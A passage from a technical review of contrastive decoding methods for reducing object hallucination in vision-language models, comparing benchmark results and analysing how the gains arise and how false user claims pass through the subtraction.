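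When the prefix has no effect, the later form returns the main pass's probabilities unchanged. With λ = 1, the published formula instead gives every token a score of zero, so all the tokens that survive the filter become equally likely. If the main pass gave "Yes" 85% and "No" 15%, both would survive the filter, and each would end up with a probability of 50%.

O'Brien and Lewis chose the (1 + α) weighting for text models to avoid this kind of side effect. Without the extra weight, a stronger contrast also shrinks the gaps between logits, which acts like a higher sampling temperature. When the two passes agree, for example, λ = 0.5 halves every gap, just as a temperature of 2 would. They also express the weighted version in probabilities:

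p(y) ∝ p_main(y) · (p_main(y) / p_contrast(y))^α

The first factor is the ordinary prediction and the second is the correction. The published ICD formula with λ = 1 keeps only the ratio inside the brackets. As α grows, the ratio dominates, and in the limit the later, weighted version always picks the token with the highest ratio. So under greedy decoding, λ = 1 corresponds to the limit of infinite α, and λ = 0.5 ranks tokens in the same order as α = 1.

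It is unclear which weighting produced the original results. The documentation of PostMindLab's code does not give the formula, but it names the two settings cd_alpha and cd_beta, which matches VCD's α and β rather than the ICD paper's λ and α. Wang and colleagues also say they chose λ = 1 to agree with earlier studies, including the VCD paper, which uses a strength of 1 in the (1 + α) form. Both details suggest that the experiments used VCD's weighting, but neither proves it. Someone who rebuilt ICD from the published formula might therefore get a much stronger contrast than the experiments used.

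### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested ICD on InstructBLIP and miniGPT4, both with language models of about 7 billion parameters. They used plain sampling throughout, with a filter threshold of 0.1, and compared ICD with VCD and with sampling alone. The table gives accuracy in percent on the adversarial POPE questions:

| Model | Pictures | Sampling | VCD | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
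| InstructBLIP | COCO | 75.84 | 79.56 | 80.87 |
| InstructBLIP | A-OKVQA | 70.71 | 74.33 | 74.42 |
| InstructBLIP | GQA | 70.56 | 75.08 | 75.17 |
| miniGPT4 | COCO | 59.42 | 62.07 | 64.36 |
| miniGPT4 | A-OKVQA | 58.88 | 60.67 | 60.71 |
| miniGPT4 | GQA | 56.75 | 57.78 | 59.64 |

ICD beat sampling in every row, and on the random and popular questions too. Its lead over VCD was much less consistent. In three of the six rows, the lead was about a tenth of a point or less, which is too small to be meaningful when the answers are drawn at random. Averaged over all nine question sets, ICD's accuracy was 1.1 points higher than VCD's for InstructBLIP and 2.4 points higher for miniGPT4.

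On the adversarial COCO questions, the published precision and recall imply that InstructBLIP affirmed about 19% of the absent objects with ICD, down from 27%, while it affirmed slightly more of the present ones (81%, up from 79%). On the adversarial A-OKVQA questions, however, MiniGPT4's recall rose from 68.5% to 77.7% but its precision only from 58.6% to 59.3%, which implies that it affirmed more of the absent objects as well as more of the present ones.

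The gains looked larger on the four MME subtasks for hallucination. InstructBLIP's total rose from 338 to 427 with ICD, compared with 367 for VCD. Its score for questions about position rose from 57 to 77 with ICD but fell to 55 with VCD. MiniGPT4's total rose from 150 to 230 with ICD. But random yes-or-no guessing would earn about 75 of the 200 points available on each subtask, or 300 over the four, and MiniGPT4 stayed below that even with ICD. Scoring worse than guessing probably means that it failed to give usable answers to many questions, so part of its gain may come from answering in the right form more often.

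With miniGPT4, ICD beat both sampling and VCD on all 14 MME subtasks. With InstructBLIP, it did worse than VCD on landmarks, reading text in images, commonsense reasoning and translation. Wang and colleagues suggest that these tasks depend more on fine visual discrimination.

In InstructBLIP's captions for the COCO validation pictures, ICD also reduced the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 10.7% to 8.0%, while VCD reduced it to 9.3%. Unlike the M3ID experiments, this one did not check how many of the real objects the captions still mentioned. For longer free-form answers, the evidence is two examples. In one, the ordinary answer to a still from *Titanic* described the couple on the bow as two women, and the ICD answer named Jack and Rose.

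Because the two methods disturb different parts of the input, Wang and colleagues also combined them. They ran VCD with the normal instruction and again with the disturbed one, then subtracted the second result from the first. With InstructBLIP, the combination did better than ICD alone on six MME subtasks, such as colour, landmarks and reading text. It did worse on five others, including counting, position and calculation.

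## What produces the gains on object hallucination tests

Most of the original results for VCD and ICD compare the method with plain sampling, and most come from yes-or-no questions. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that these two choices explain the improvement on POPE. On their account, the subtraction makes a model answer "Yes" more often, which helps if it had been answering "No" too often, and the plausibility filter makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding, which is more accurate on such questions. Neither effect requires the model to interpret the image any better.

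### More "Yes" answers

To take sampling out of the comparison, Yin and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, with and without VCD. They recorded its accuracy and its Yes rate, the share of questions it answered with "Yes". Half of POPE's questions are about present objects, so these two figures also determine how many present and absent objects the model affirmed. All figures are percentages:

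| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Yes rate | Present objects affirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |

VCD makes the model answer "Yes" more often whether or not the object is present, an effect called the Yes shift. On the random COCO questions, the model affirmed absent objects almost four times as often with VCD, but its accuracy still rose. It had been missing many present objects, and VCD corrected more of those misses than it added false affirmations. On the adversarial GQA questions, the model already answered "Yes" slightly too often, so the Yes shift lowered its accuracy.

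The shift comes from the contrast pass, in which LLaVA-1.5 tends to answer "No", as Lee and colleagues also found. Yin and colleagues found that, with noised COCO pictures, LLaVA answered "Yes" for only 1.5% of absent objects, fewer than with the clean pictures, and for 55% of present ones. The noise mostly hid objects, whereas VCD's designers expected it to make the model invent them.

A counting question shows the same effect. LLaVA wrongly answered four when asked how many uncut fruits were in a picture. As the noise increased, its answer fell to three, then two, then zero, and VCD still gave four. Yin and colleagues conclude that contrast passes do not induce hallucinations at all. That conclusion is too strong, because noise did make models call a black banana yellow in the original VCD experiments. But Yin and colleagues' figures clearly contradict the intended mechanism for questions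 about whether an object is present.

Averaged over the three COCO question sets, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an accuracy of 85.6% with VCD and 85.5% with greedy decoding. VCD raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and by 1.3 points for Qwen-VL. Both of those models also started with Yes rates of about 40%. On pictures from A-OKVQA and GQA, where the starting Yes rates were mostly closer to 50%, VCD lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of question set and LLaVA model.

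The Yes shift does not explain all of those losses. On the random A-OKVQA questions, VCD moved the smaller LLaVA's Yes rate from 45.1% to 52.0%, closer to the correct 50%, yet accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.8%.

Greedy decoding also did better than VCD outside POPE. VCD lowered the score on MME's perception tasks from 1,475 to 1,390 and raised the share of captions with an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

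### Sham methods with similar scores

If answering "Yes" more often is enough to improve the score, a method that ignores the image should improve it too. Yin and colleagues built two such methods. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" differ by less than a threshold.

The table gives accuracy in percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO pictures, with greedy decoding throughout:

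| Questions | Greedy | VCD | Added prompt | Close calls become "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Popular | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 87.3 |
| Adversarial | 83.6 | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.6 |

The threshold method beat VCD on all three sets, and did so with the larger LLaVA and Qwen-VL as well. On A-OKVQA and GQA, where the models were less biased towards "No", it often lowered accuracy, as VCD did.

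These results show that a gain of this size on POPE is not evidence that a model uses the image better. They don't prove that VCD works the same way as the sham methods, because two methods can reach the same score by changing different answers. Finding out whether it does requires looking at how the subtraction affects answers to individual questions.

### How the filter changes sampling

Yin and colleagues give the example of a picture without a cell phone. When asked whether there is one, LLaVA gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so sampling gives the wrong answer about 9% of the time. At its default setting, the filter discards "Yes", so sampling always gives the right answer without any subtraction.

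The filter has no effect when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are closer. If "Yes" had a probability of 30%, the filter would keep it, and sampling would still choose it 30% of the time. The filter therefore closes only part of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding. On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 83.6% with sampling, 85.4% with sampling and the filter, and 87.1% with greedy decoding.

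Yin and colleagues applied the filter alone to the GQA questions to see how much of the published gains it could explain. Averaged over three models and three question sets, it added 1.4 points to plain sampling. (They put the gain at about 2.5%, but the individual results range from 1.2 to 1.6 points.) Of the full methods, which include the same filter, VCD added 2.0 points, SID 1.2 and ICD 0.9. So the filter can account for roughly two thirds of VCD's gain, and the subtraction in SID and ICD seems to have slightly reduced the filter's benefit.

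The filter explained less of the gain on the random COCO questions, where it added 1.8 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 4.2 for VCD. Under sampling, the model answered "Yes" to only 39.8% of those questions, so the shift toward "Yes" could account for much of the remaining gain.

The ICD results in this study call for some caution. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on all six sets of COCO and A-OKVQA questions, ICD's accuracy, F1 and Yes rate are identical to those of the filter alone. The prefix may have had no effect in this set-up, or someone may have copied the figures from one row to another.

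Sampling is easy to beat on other visual questions too. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with six kinds of sampling on three models, three benchmarks and three temperatures. In 24 of the 27 combinations, greedy decoding beat the best kind of sampling by more than the variation between runs. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, replacing plain sampling at a temperature of 1 with greedy decoding raised accuracy from 76.1% to 83.1% on questions about charts, and from 28.4% to 35.3% on a set of visual puzzles. These gains of about 7 points are larger than most of those reported for contrastive decoding.

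Researchers have nevertheless kept using sampling to test new methods. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025), for example, describes a method that contrasts early and late layers of the vision encoder. Its POPE experiments use sampling and compare the method with regular decoding and VCD.

### The effect on individual "Yes" answers

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether the subtraction treats hallucinated answers differently from correct ones. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO pictures. With greedy decoding, the model answered "Yes" correctly 3,453 times and incorrectly about 260 times.

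For each question, the logit gap is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", measured once in the main pass and once in the contrast pass. With α = 1, contrastive decoding adds the difference between the two gaps (main minus contrast) to the main pass's gap. A positive difference pushes the answer towards "Yes", and a negative one towards "No". To reduce hallucination, the difference should be negative for false "Yes" answers and should leave the correct ones unchanged.

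The AUC measures how well the push separates false "Yes" answers from correct ones. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen false "Yes" is pushed further towards "No", or less far towards "Yes", than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| Average push on false "Yes" answers | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
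| Average push on correct "Yes" answers | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
| False "Yes" answers pushed further towards "Yes" | 96.5% | 25.7% | 79.7% |

VCD's AUC is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and VCD made 96.5% of the false answers more probable. Increasing the contrast strength would push those answers further in the wrong direction. ICD pushed in the right direction on average, but only by −0.17. The median gap between "Yes" and "No" on these questions was 3.16, so a push that small would seldom change an answer.

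SID was somewhat selective, pushing correct answers towards "Yes" about twice as strongly as false ones. Bendre and colleagues consider this selectivity too weak to be useful, because whether an answer was false explained less than 3% of the variation in how strongly SID pushed it.

Bendre and colleagues checked whether the test was sensitive enough to detect a useful effect. They constructed an artificial push designed to oppose "Yes" when the object was probably absent, and it reached an AUC of 0.885. They also found that adding a selective component to VCD's push would have produced a detectable change, even if the component was only about a twenty-fourth of the push's average size.

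Bendre and colleagues explain this by arguing that information available in both the main pass and the contrast pass largely cancels in the subtraction. From the eighth of the model's 32 layers onwards, a simple classifier could tell from the main pass's activations whether the object was present. It could also do so, less accurately, from the contrast pass, where its AUC at the output was 0.78 for VCD, which adds noise to the image, and 0.94 for ICD, which leaves the image intact. The explanation is plausible for ICD in particular, but finding the same information in both passes doesn't prove that it contributes equally to both sets of logits.

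### One constant for every question

The AUC covers only questions the model had answered "Yes", whereas VCD's gains on COCO come mostly from changing a wrong "No" to "Yes". VCD could therefore fail this test and still be good at finding objects the model had missed. Bendre and colleagues address this possibility in a second experiment that uses all 9,000 questions.

One experiment replaced contrastive decoding's subtraction with a constant, added to the gap between the "Yes" and "No" scores on every question. The constant contains no information about any picture. The best value, 0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for both VCD and ICD, and 85.89% for SID. Adding 0.84 means answering "Yes" whenever its probability is above about 30%, counting only the two answers. This is nearly the same rule as Yin and colleagues' threshold method.

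Bendre and colleagues chose the best constant on the same questions they then scored. This inflates its accuracy, but only slightly, because one number can't be fitted very closely to 9,000 questions. They also tried a constant they hadn't chosen for its accuracy, VCD's own average push of 1.23. It scored 86.48%, which is 1.4 points better than VCD. The variation in VCD's push from one question to the next, which was supposed to come from the image, therefore made the answers worse. Replacing the push with its average in the same way raised SID's accuracy by half a point and lowered ICD's by a tenth of a point.

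As with the sham methods, which constant helps depends on the starting Yes rate. In this experiment the rate was 41%, so there was room for more "Yes" answers. VCD raised it to 48%. The published accuracy and Yes rate imply that the share of questions about absent objects answered "Yes" rose from 5.7% to 13.2%.

### Captions, greedy decoding and random noise

Yes-or-no questions can't show what happens in longer answers, where the model chooses which objects to mention. Bendre and colleagues therefore had three models describe 500 COCO pictures in detail. The table gives the percentage of captions with at least one invented object, so lower is better:

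| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the filter alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest percentage for every model. The filter alone beat VCD on all three models, even though VCD includes the same filter, so the subtraction apparently cancelled much of the filter's benefit. SID did better than the filter alone on LLaVA, but not on the two newer models.

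In another test on LLaVA, Bendre and colleagues kept the filter but replaced the subtraction's adjustment to each token's logit with random noise of the same average and spread. The share of captions with an invented object fell to 51.4% with noise matched to VCD and 51.5% with noise matched to SID. Random noise did better than VCD and about as well as SID. It also did slightly better than the filter alone. There is no reason to expect noise to help, so differences of about two points in this experiment are probably chance, but VCD's deficit of nearly six points is harder to explain that way.

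The results for individual object words are similar. In LLaVA's captions, VCD raised the scores of 61% of the real objects and 67% of the invented ones. Those figures may exaggerate the problem, because a word is more likely to appear in a caption if the subtraction raised its score. Among the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, chosen or not, VCD raised the scores of about half of each kind. SID on LLaVA was the only clear exception among nine combinations of model and method. It raised the scores of 59% of the real objects but only 39% of the invented ones, as the theory predicts.

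A different contrast was weakly linked to invented objects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, compared each caption word's probability with and without the image's features. On 50 COCO pictures, the difference predicted which words were hallucinated with an AUC of 0.588. They report that it outperformed the model's uncertainty, which had an AUC of 0.380. But an AUC below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards, and reversing it would give 0.620. The difference was therefore no better a predictor than uncertainty, which needs only one pass through the model.

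### A true object against four false ones

Chen and colleagues designed *CONCOR* to remove "Yes" and "No" answers from the test. In each of its 2,000 main questions, the model sees a COCO picture and has to pick the only one of five objects that is visible. The four false options are an object that often appears with something in the picture, one that suits the whole scene, one that doesn't suit it, and one picked at random. For a picture with a backpack, a book, a phone and a knife, the true option is "backpack" and the false ones are "person", "dining table", "zebra" and "sink".

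The model answers with a letter, so Chen and colleagues ask each question five times, with each object under each letter once, to keep a preference for a particular letter from distorting the comparison. For each option, they subtract the contrast-pass logit from the main-pass logit before any filtering. If this difference is higher for the true object than the average for the false ones, the contrast favours the true object.

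The table gives the accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the percentage of questions on which the contrast favoured the true object:

| Model | Sampling | VCD | ICD | SID | AvisC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.1 | 69.2 (41.6) | 77.5 (93.6) | 81.5 (74.7) | 83.1 (98.3) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.2 | 85.1 (60.8) | 87.7 (83.3) | 93.0 (97.0) | 91.0 (98.5) |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 47.2 | 41.2 (33.9) | 41.7 (42.4) | 50.1 (75.1) | 71.3 (97.2) |
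| InstructBLIP-13B | 21.8 | 20.6 (40.9) | 12.8 (5.6) | 31.6 (88.3) | 39.8 (92.0) |

VCD lowered the accuracy of every model. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it favoured the true object less than half the time, and this remained so with other ways of choosing the false options and with pictures from two other collections. This agrees with the POPE studies that VCD's contrast does little to separate present objects from absent ones. Here there was also no general bias towards "No" for VCD to offset.

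ICD helped both LLaVA models and harmed both InstructBLIP models. For InstructBLIP, Chen and colleagues put the confusing prefix only in the Q-Former, where it had worked best in the original ICD experiments, so poor placement doesn't explain the harm. The result also varied with the question format. On 200 questions with several true objects, ICD favoured the true objects 86% of the time for InstructBLIP-13B and raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 55.0%. It still lowered InstructBLIP-7B's accuracy on these questions.

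Increasing the contrast strength from 1 to 3 magnified these differences. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, ICD's accuracy rose to 83.2% and AvisC's to 87.2%, while VCD's fell to 63.3%. SID's fell to 77.2% because its contrast strongly favored the wrong answer on about a quarter of the questions. At the default strength, SID had corrected 288 wrong answers and made 81 correct ones wrong, while ICD had corrected 135 and made only 8 wrong.

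These accuracies come from sampling at a temperature of 1, and the study has no greedy baseline. When sampling, a contrast can raise accuracy without correcting any mistake, by making the true object more likely when the model already prefers it. Suppose the main pass gives the true object a logit of 2 and a false one a logit of 1, and the contrast pass gives them 1.6 and 0.8. The combined scores are 2.4 and 1.2, so sampling picks the true object 77% of the time instead of 73%, but greedy decoding would have picked it even without the contrast. Some of the gains for ICD, SID and AvisC could therefore come from strengthening the model's existing preference. This cannot explain the decline in VCD's accuracy.

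### AvisC and the missing greedy baseline

AvisC had the most consistent contrast in *CONCOR*. It comes from *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (2024), in which Woo, Kim and colleagues observed that models direct much of their attention to a few image tokens, even when the picture is a single colour. Removing these tokens hardly changed the model's predictions, while removing the others often made "Yes" and "No" almost equally likely. This suggests that the tokens with less attention held most of the useful detail.

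AvisC uses the heavily attended tokens, which Woo and colleagues call blind tokens, for its contrast pass:

1. It selects the layers that direct the most attention to the image.
2. It averages the attention that each image token receives in those layers and marks as blind any token more than one standard deviation above the mean.
3. It sets all the other image tokens to zero and runs the contrast pass.
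4. It subtracts the resulting logits, as VCD does, but with a contrast strength of 2.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and 3 for InstructBLIP.

SID does nearly the opposite, since its contrast pass keeps the tokens with the least attention. Both methods did well in *CONCOR*, so the results do not show which image tokens a contrast pass should keep.

Chen and colleagues also ran the four methods on the 9,000 COCO questions from POPE, using LLaVA-1.5-7B with sampling:

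| Decoding | Present objects affirmed (%) | Absent objects affirmed (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74.36 | 8.11 | 83.12 |
| VCD | 76.64 | 10.36 | 83.14 |
| ICD | 72.91 | 7.02 | 82.94 |
| SID | 78.31 | 8.91 | 84.70 |
| AvisC | 76.02 | 7.04 | 84.49 |

VCD and SID shift answers towards "Yes", and ICD shifts them slightly towards "No". Only AvisC both increases "Yes" answers for objects that are present and reduces them for objects that are absent. Chen and colleagues interpret this as genuine suppression of hallucination, because a uniform shift towards one answer could not improve both figures.

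However, switching from sampling to greedy decoding can also improve both figures. In Bendre and colleagues' experiment with the same model and POPE sets, greedy decoding produced a "yes" for 76.7% of the present objects and 5.7% of the absent ones, for an accuracy of 85.5%. All three figures are better than AvisC's, so AvisC's result doesn't establish an advantage over greedy decoding. The comparison is not exact, because the two teams may have worded their prompts differently.

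The original AvisC results have the same limitation, and they vary considerably by model. On the adversarial COCO questions, AvisC raised InstructBLIP's accuracy from 73.1% to 81.6% but LLaVA-1.5's only from 77.1% to 77.5%. It did not help LLaVA in free descriptions. On AMBER, a benchmark that includes image descriptions, Chen and colleagues found hallucinations in 48.0% of LLaVA's responses with AvisC and 46.4% without it. ICD lowered the 46.4% rate to 40.2%, and SID lowered it to 39.0%. Chen and colleagues link AvisC's poor result partly to the wording of its captions.

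### Why the studies disagree

The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement about VCD. The original VCD paper and Yin and colleagues report almost the same gain for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding on the random COCO questions, but they interpret it differently and give different weight to the larger gains over sampling.

The starting Yes rate also differs between studies, even for the same model and questions. Woo and colleagues left out the usual instruction to answer in one word, and their LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to about 52% of the random COCO questions under sampling, compared with 40% in Yin and colleagues' runs. VCD lowered LLaVA's accuracy on seven of Woo and colleagues' nine question sets, even though the baseline was sampling. This would be expected from the Yes shift, since there were fewer missed objects to recover. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*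 (2025) also reports a leaning towards "Yes", with models using greedy decoding more confident when they answered "Yes" than when they answered "No".

In the earlier SID paper, Huo and colleagues had already found that contrastive methods can score below greedy decoding. On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 88.8% with greedy decoding, 87.8% with VCD and 87.9% with ICD. But on the adversarial questions, VCD raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.9%, and ICD raised it to 80.2%. This pattern is harder to reconcile with the other results, because Yin and colleagues found that VCD helped on the random questions and hurt on the adversarial ones.

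Part of the difference could again come from the starting Yes rate. Huo and colleagues' accuracy and F1 imply that the model already answered "Yes" to about 48% of the random questions, which left little room for improvement. But their adversarial result does not fit the Yes shift, because the same calculation implies that VCD lowered the Yes rate from about 58% to 50%. It also implies that the model with VCD answered "Yes" for 89% of the present objects in the random set and 81% in the adversarial set. These figures should be similar, since the sets differ mainly in their absent objects, and in Yin and colleagues' runs both are 85%. The adversarial gain is therefore weak evidence against the Yes shift.

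Even the direction of ICD's effect is inconsistent. ICD slightly lowered LLaVA's Yes rate in experiments by Bendre and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. In experiments by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, it raised the share of present objects that LLaVA affirmed in the random set from 73% to 87%. The published precision implies that the share of absent objects affirmed also rose, from about 6% to 15%. The base model and question type were the same, so the difference most likely comes from the wording and position of the prefix and other implementation details. ICD results may therefore not carry over from one implementation to another.

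Question format also matters, but it doesn't consistently predict which method helps. In BUZZY's multiple-choice tests, VCD did better than greedy decoding on average and ICD did worse. In *CONCOR*'s multiple-choice questions, VCD hurt performance and ICD helped the LLaVA models. The two studies used different models, and BUZZY's questions covered much more than which objects are visible.

BUZZY's gain over greedy decoding is the best evidence here that subtraction can help by itself, because its questions had no "Yes" option to favour. Tests on audio models provide similar evidence. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that a contrast pass with altered audio raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on one benchmark from 69.6% with greedy decoding to 82.7%. The same method added only 1.1 points for DeSTA2.5-Audio, and it lowered Audio Flamingo 3's average on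 another benchmark from 75.0% to 73.9%. Yin and colleagues' claim that the gains are "entirely unrelated" to reducing hallucination is therefore well supported for VCD on POPE, but it doesn't extend to every contrast pass and task.

### A defence of more "Yes" answers

Later work on contrastive decoding has tended to accept the criticism or work around it. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) cites Yin and colleagues' explanation of the POPE gains without disputing it. The energy-guided decoding paper reports both accuracy and the gap between the Yes rate and the correct rate, which makes a simple shift in that rate easier to spot. Some newer comparisons also show little gain to explain. In *RVSD* (2026), VCD raised Qwen-VL's average POPE accuracy by only 0.5 points, even though the baseline used sampling.

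*SDCD* (2026) interprets additional "Yes" answers more favourably. It describes a variant of VCD that uses an image with disrupted structure in the contrast pass. In one test, the method raised the share of present objects that the model affirmed by about 7.5 points, to 72.07%, with an F1 of 83.38%. Those figures imply that the model affirmed fewer than 1% of absent objects. The paper therefore describes the change as correcting a bias towards "over-refusal" without adding hallucinations.

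This is a reasonable defence of the result, because a model that misses more than a quarter of the objects in an image answers "Yes" too rarely, and correcting this would help users. It is a weaker defence of the method, because Bendre and colleagues got the same kind of improvement by adding a constant, without a second pass. *SDCD* also reports 85.90% for LLaVA-1.5 on the random COCO questions, up from 82.93% with regular decoding, but greedy decoding alone reached 87.1% in Yin and colleagues' experiments.

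## How a false claim passes through the subtraction

All of those tests used neutral questions, so nothing the user said contradicted the image. When a user says something false about the image, VCD and ICD each keep that claim in both passes. The derivation here applies their formulas to a simple additive model with invented numbers. It shows which effects the subtraction can have on the claim and what they depend on, but it doesn't measure any real system.

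### An additive model of a misled answer

Suppose a photograph shows a garden without a dog, and the user writes, "Is there a dog in the image? I think there is." The answer depends on the logit gap between "Yes" and "No", or margin for short, which is positive when "Yes" is ahead. The additive model treats the margin in the main pass as a sum of three parts:

margin = V + P + C

Suppose the evidence from the image, V, is −2 because the picture shows no dog, the language prior, P, is 0.5 because gardens often have dogs, and the effect of the user's claim, C, is 2.5. Without the claim, the margin is −1.5, which gives "No" a probability of 82%. The claim raises the margin to +1.0, which gives "Yes" a probability of 73%.

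Real models seem to combine text and images in roughly this way. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models 2,765 questions, each with an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. They blurred the images, replaced random words in the passages, and measured how strongly each model preferred the text's answer. They then tried to predict this preference by adding the model's preference with neither source, the effect of the passage alone and the effect of the image alone, with a fixed weight for each source. On new questions with both sources damaged, the sum explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for Gemma3-4B.

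The support is indirect because a passage saying that the sky is grey differs from a user's opinion, and the models chose between two descriptions rather than between "Yes" and "No".

### VCD gives the image more weight

VCD's contrast pass has the same prompt, so the prior and the claim are still there. If the noise leaves a fraction e of the image evidence, the margin in the contrast pass is eV + P + C. The subtraction then gives

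(1 + α)(V + P + C) − α(eV + P + C) = V(1 + α − αe) + P + C

The claim comes out with exactly the weight it had before. Only the image evidence changes, and with e = 0.2 and α = 1 it counts 1.8 times as much:

| | Image | Prior | Claim | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pass | −2.0 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 | Yes |
| Contrast pass | −0.4 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +2.6 | Yes |
| VCD | −3.6 | +0.5 | +2.5 | −0.6 | No |

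VCD corrects the answer here by increasing the image's influence relative to the claim and the language prior. It removes none of the claim or the prior, although its designers describe it as a correction for language priors.

Leng and colleagues compare VCD with an image-generation technique that uses the same formula to make a picture follow a controlling input, such as a text description, more closely. In that technique, the second pass lacks the description, so the subtraction strengthens the description's influence. In general, the formula amplifies whatever is missing from the contrast pass and leaves unchanged whatever both passes share. Leaving the claim out of VCD's contrast pass would therefore make the claim count for more. Claim contrast does the reverse by keeping the claim in the contrast pass and leaving it out of the main scores.

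Whether the extra weight on the image is enough depends on how much evidence the image provides and how much of it the noise removes. At the noise level in the dog example, VCD reaches "No" only if α is above 0.625. With α = 1, it reaches "No" only if the noise removes more than half of the image evidence. The blurring experiments suggest that the fraction removed varies by task. A blur of only two pixels moved Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's on documents, where the answer often depends on small details. The shift was more gradual on photographs.

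If the model gets no useful evidence from the image, V is zero and the claim has the same effect with VCD as without it. If the model misreads the image, as it could with lookalike objects, VCD makes the error worse. Suppose a newspaper looks enough like a magazine to make V = +0.5, and the user falsely says there is a magazine. With the same prior and claim as before, the main margin is 3.5 and VCD raises it to 3.9.

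VCD subtracts final logits, so the image evidence also has to reach them. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside models such as LLaVA-1.6-7B when a passage contradicts the picture. When LLaVA's final answer followed the text, its early and middle layers had on average favoured the image's answer. In 85% of these failures, the preference moved towards the text at the layer where the predictions changed most sharply.

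In the additive model, the later layers might add C and leave V intact, in which case giving V more weight could restore the right answer. But they might also reduce V, leaving VCD with little to amplify. Li and colleagues measured only the relative probability of the two answers, which isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

### What else the noise might change

So far, the noise has affected only the image evidence, but a model that can barely make out the picture might also rely more on what the user says. If the claim's effect in the contrast pass is C′, its effect after the subtraction is C − α(C′ − C). With C′ = 3.5, the claim's effect falls from 2.5 to 1.5, and the VCD margin falls from −0.6 to −1.6. With C′ = 5, twice the claim's effect in the main pass, its effect after the subtraction is zero.

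*REAL* (2026) describes a method for questions that require outside knowledge, with a contrast pass that aims for this effect. This pass shuffles image patches, so the model still receives visual content but can't use it to check the conflicting text. The method also varies the strength of the subtraction by token, because penalizing tokens that involve no conflict can harm the answer.

Models follow text more when the image is blurred, but weaker image evidence would cause this even if C′ equalled C. In the dog example, the margin rises from 1.0 in the main pass to 2.6 in the contrast pass only because the evidence against a dog has shrunk. Barua and colleagues tested whether the text's influence itself changed by letting its weight depend on the image evidence. This changed the share of variation explained by no more than 0.2 percentage points for any model. C′ therefore seems to be close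 to C, at least for blurred images and background passages, and the subtraction would cancel little of the claim.

Noise can also push the contrast pass towards "No", which produces the Yes shift. Suppose it lowers the contrast margin by 3, from 2.6 to −0.4. VCD then gives 2 × 1.0 − (−0.4) = +2.4. The model answers "Yes" with a probability of 92%, so VCD has made it more likely to accept the false claim. Any push of more than 0.6 would undo the correction.

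A push of 3 is not extreme, because it makes VCD raise the dog margin by 1.4 overall, less than half the average rise of 3.32 that Bendre and colleagues measured on neutral questions that LLaVA-1.5 had wrongly answered "Yes". But those prompts contained no claim, and a claim could change how the model answers about a noised picture. If noise also strengthened the claim, C′ would have to exceed 4.9, almost double the claim's original strength, before VCD returned to "No".

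### Claims of presence and claims of absence

The Yes shift pushes in the same direction whatever the user claims, so it should make it harder to correct a false claim that something is present and easier to correct a false claim that something is absent.

To compare the two, suppose another photograph shows a dog in an office, where the prior leans slightly towards "No", and the user says that there is no dog. All the numbers from the first example change sign:

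| | User falsely says there is a dog | User falsely says there is no dog |
|---|---|---|
| Image evidence | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Prior | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Claim | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Main pass | +1.0 (Yes, wrong) | −1.0 (No, wrong) |
| VCD | −0.6 (No, right) | +0.6 (Yes, right) |
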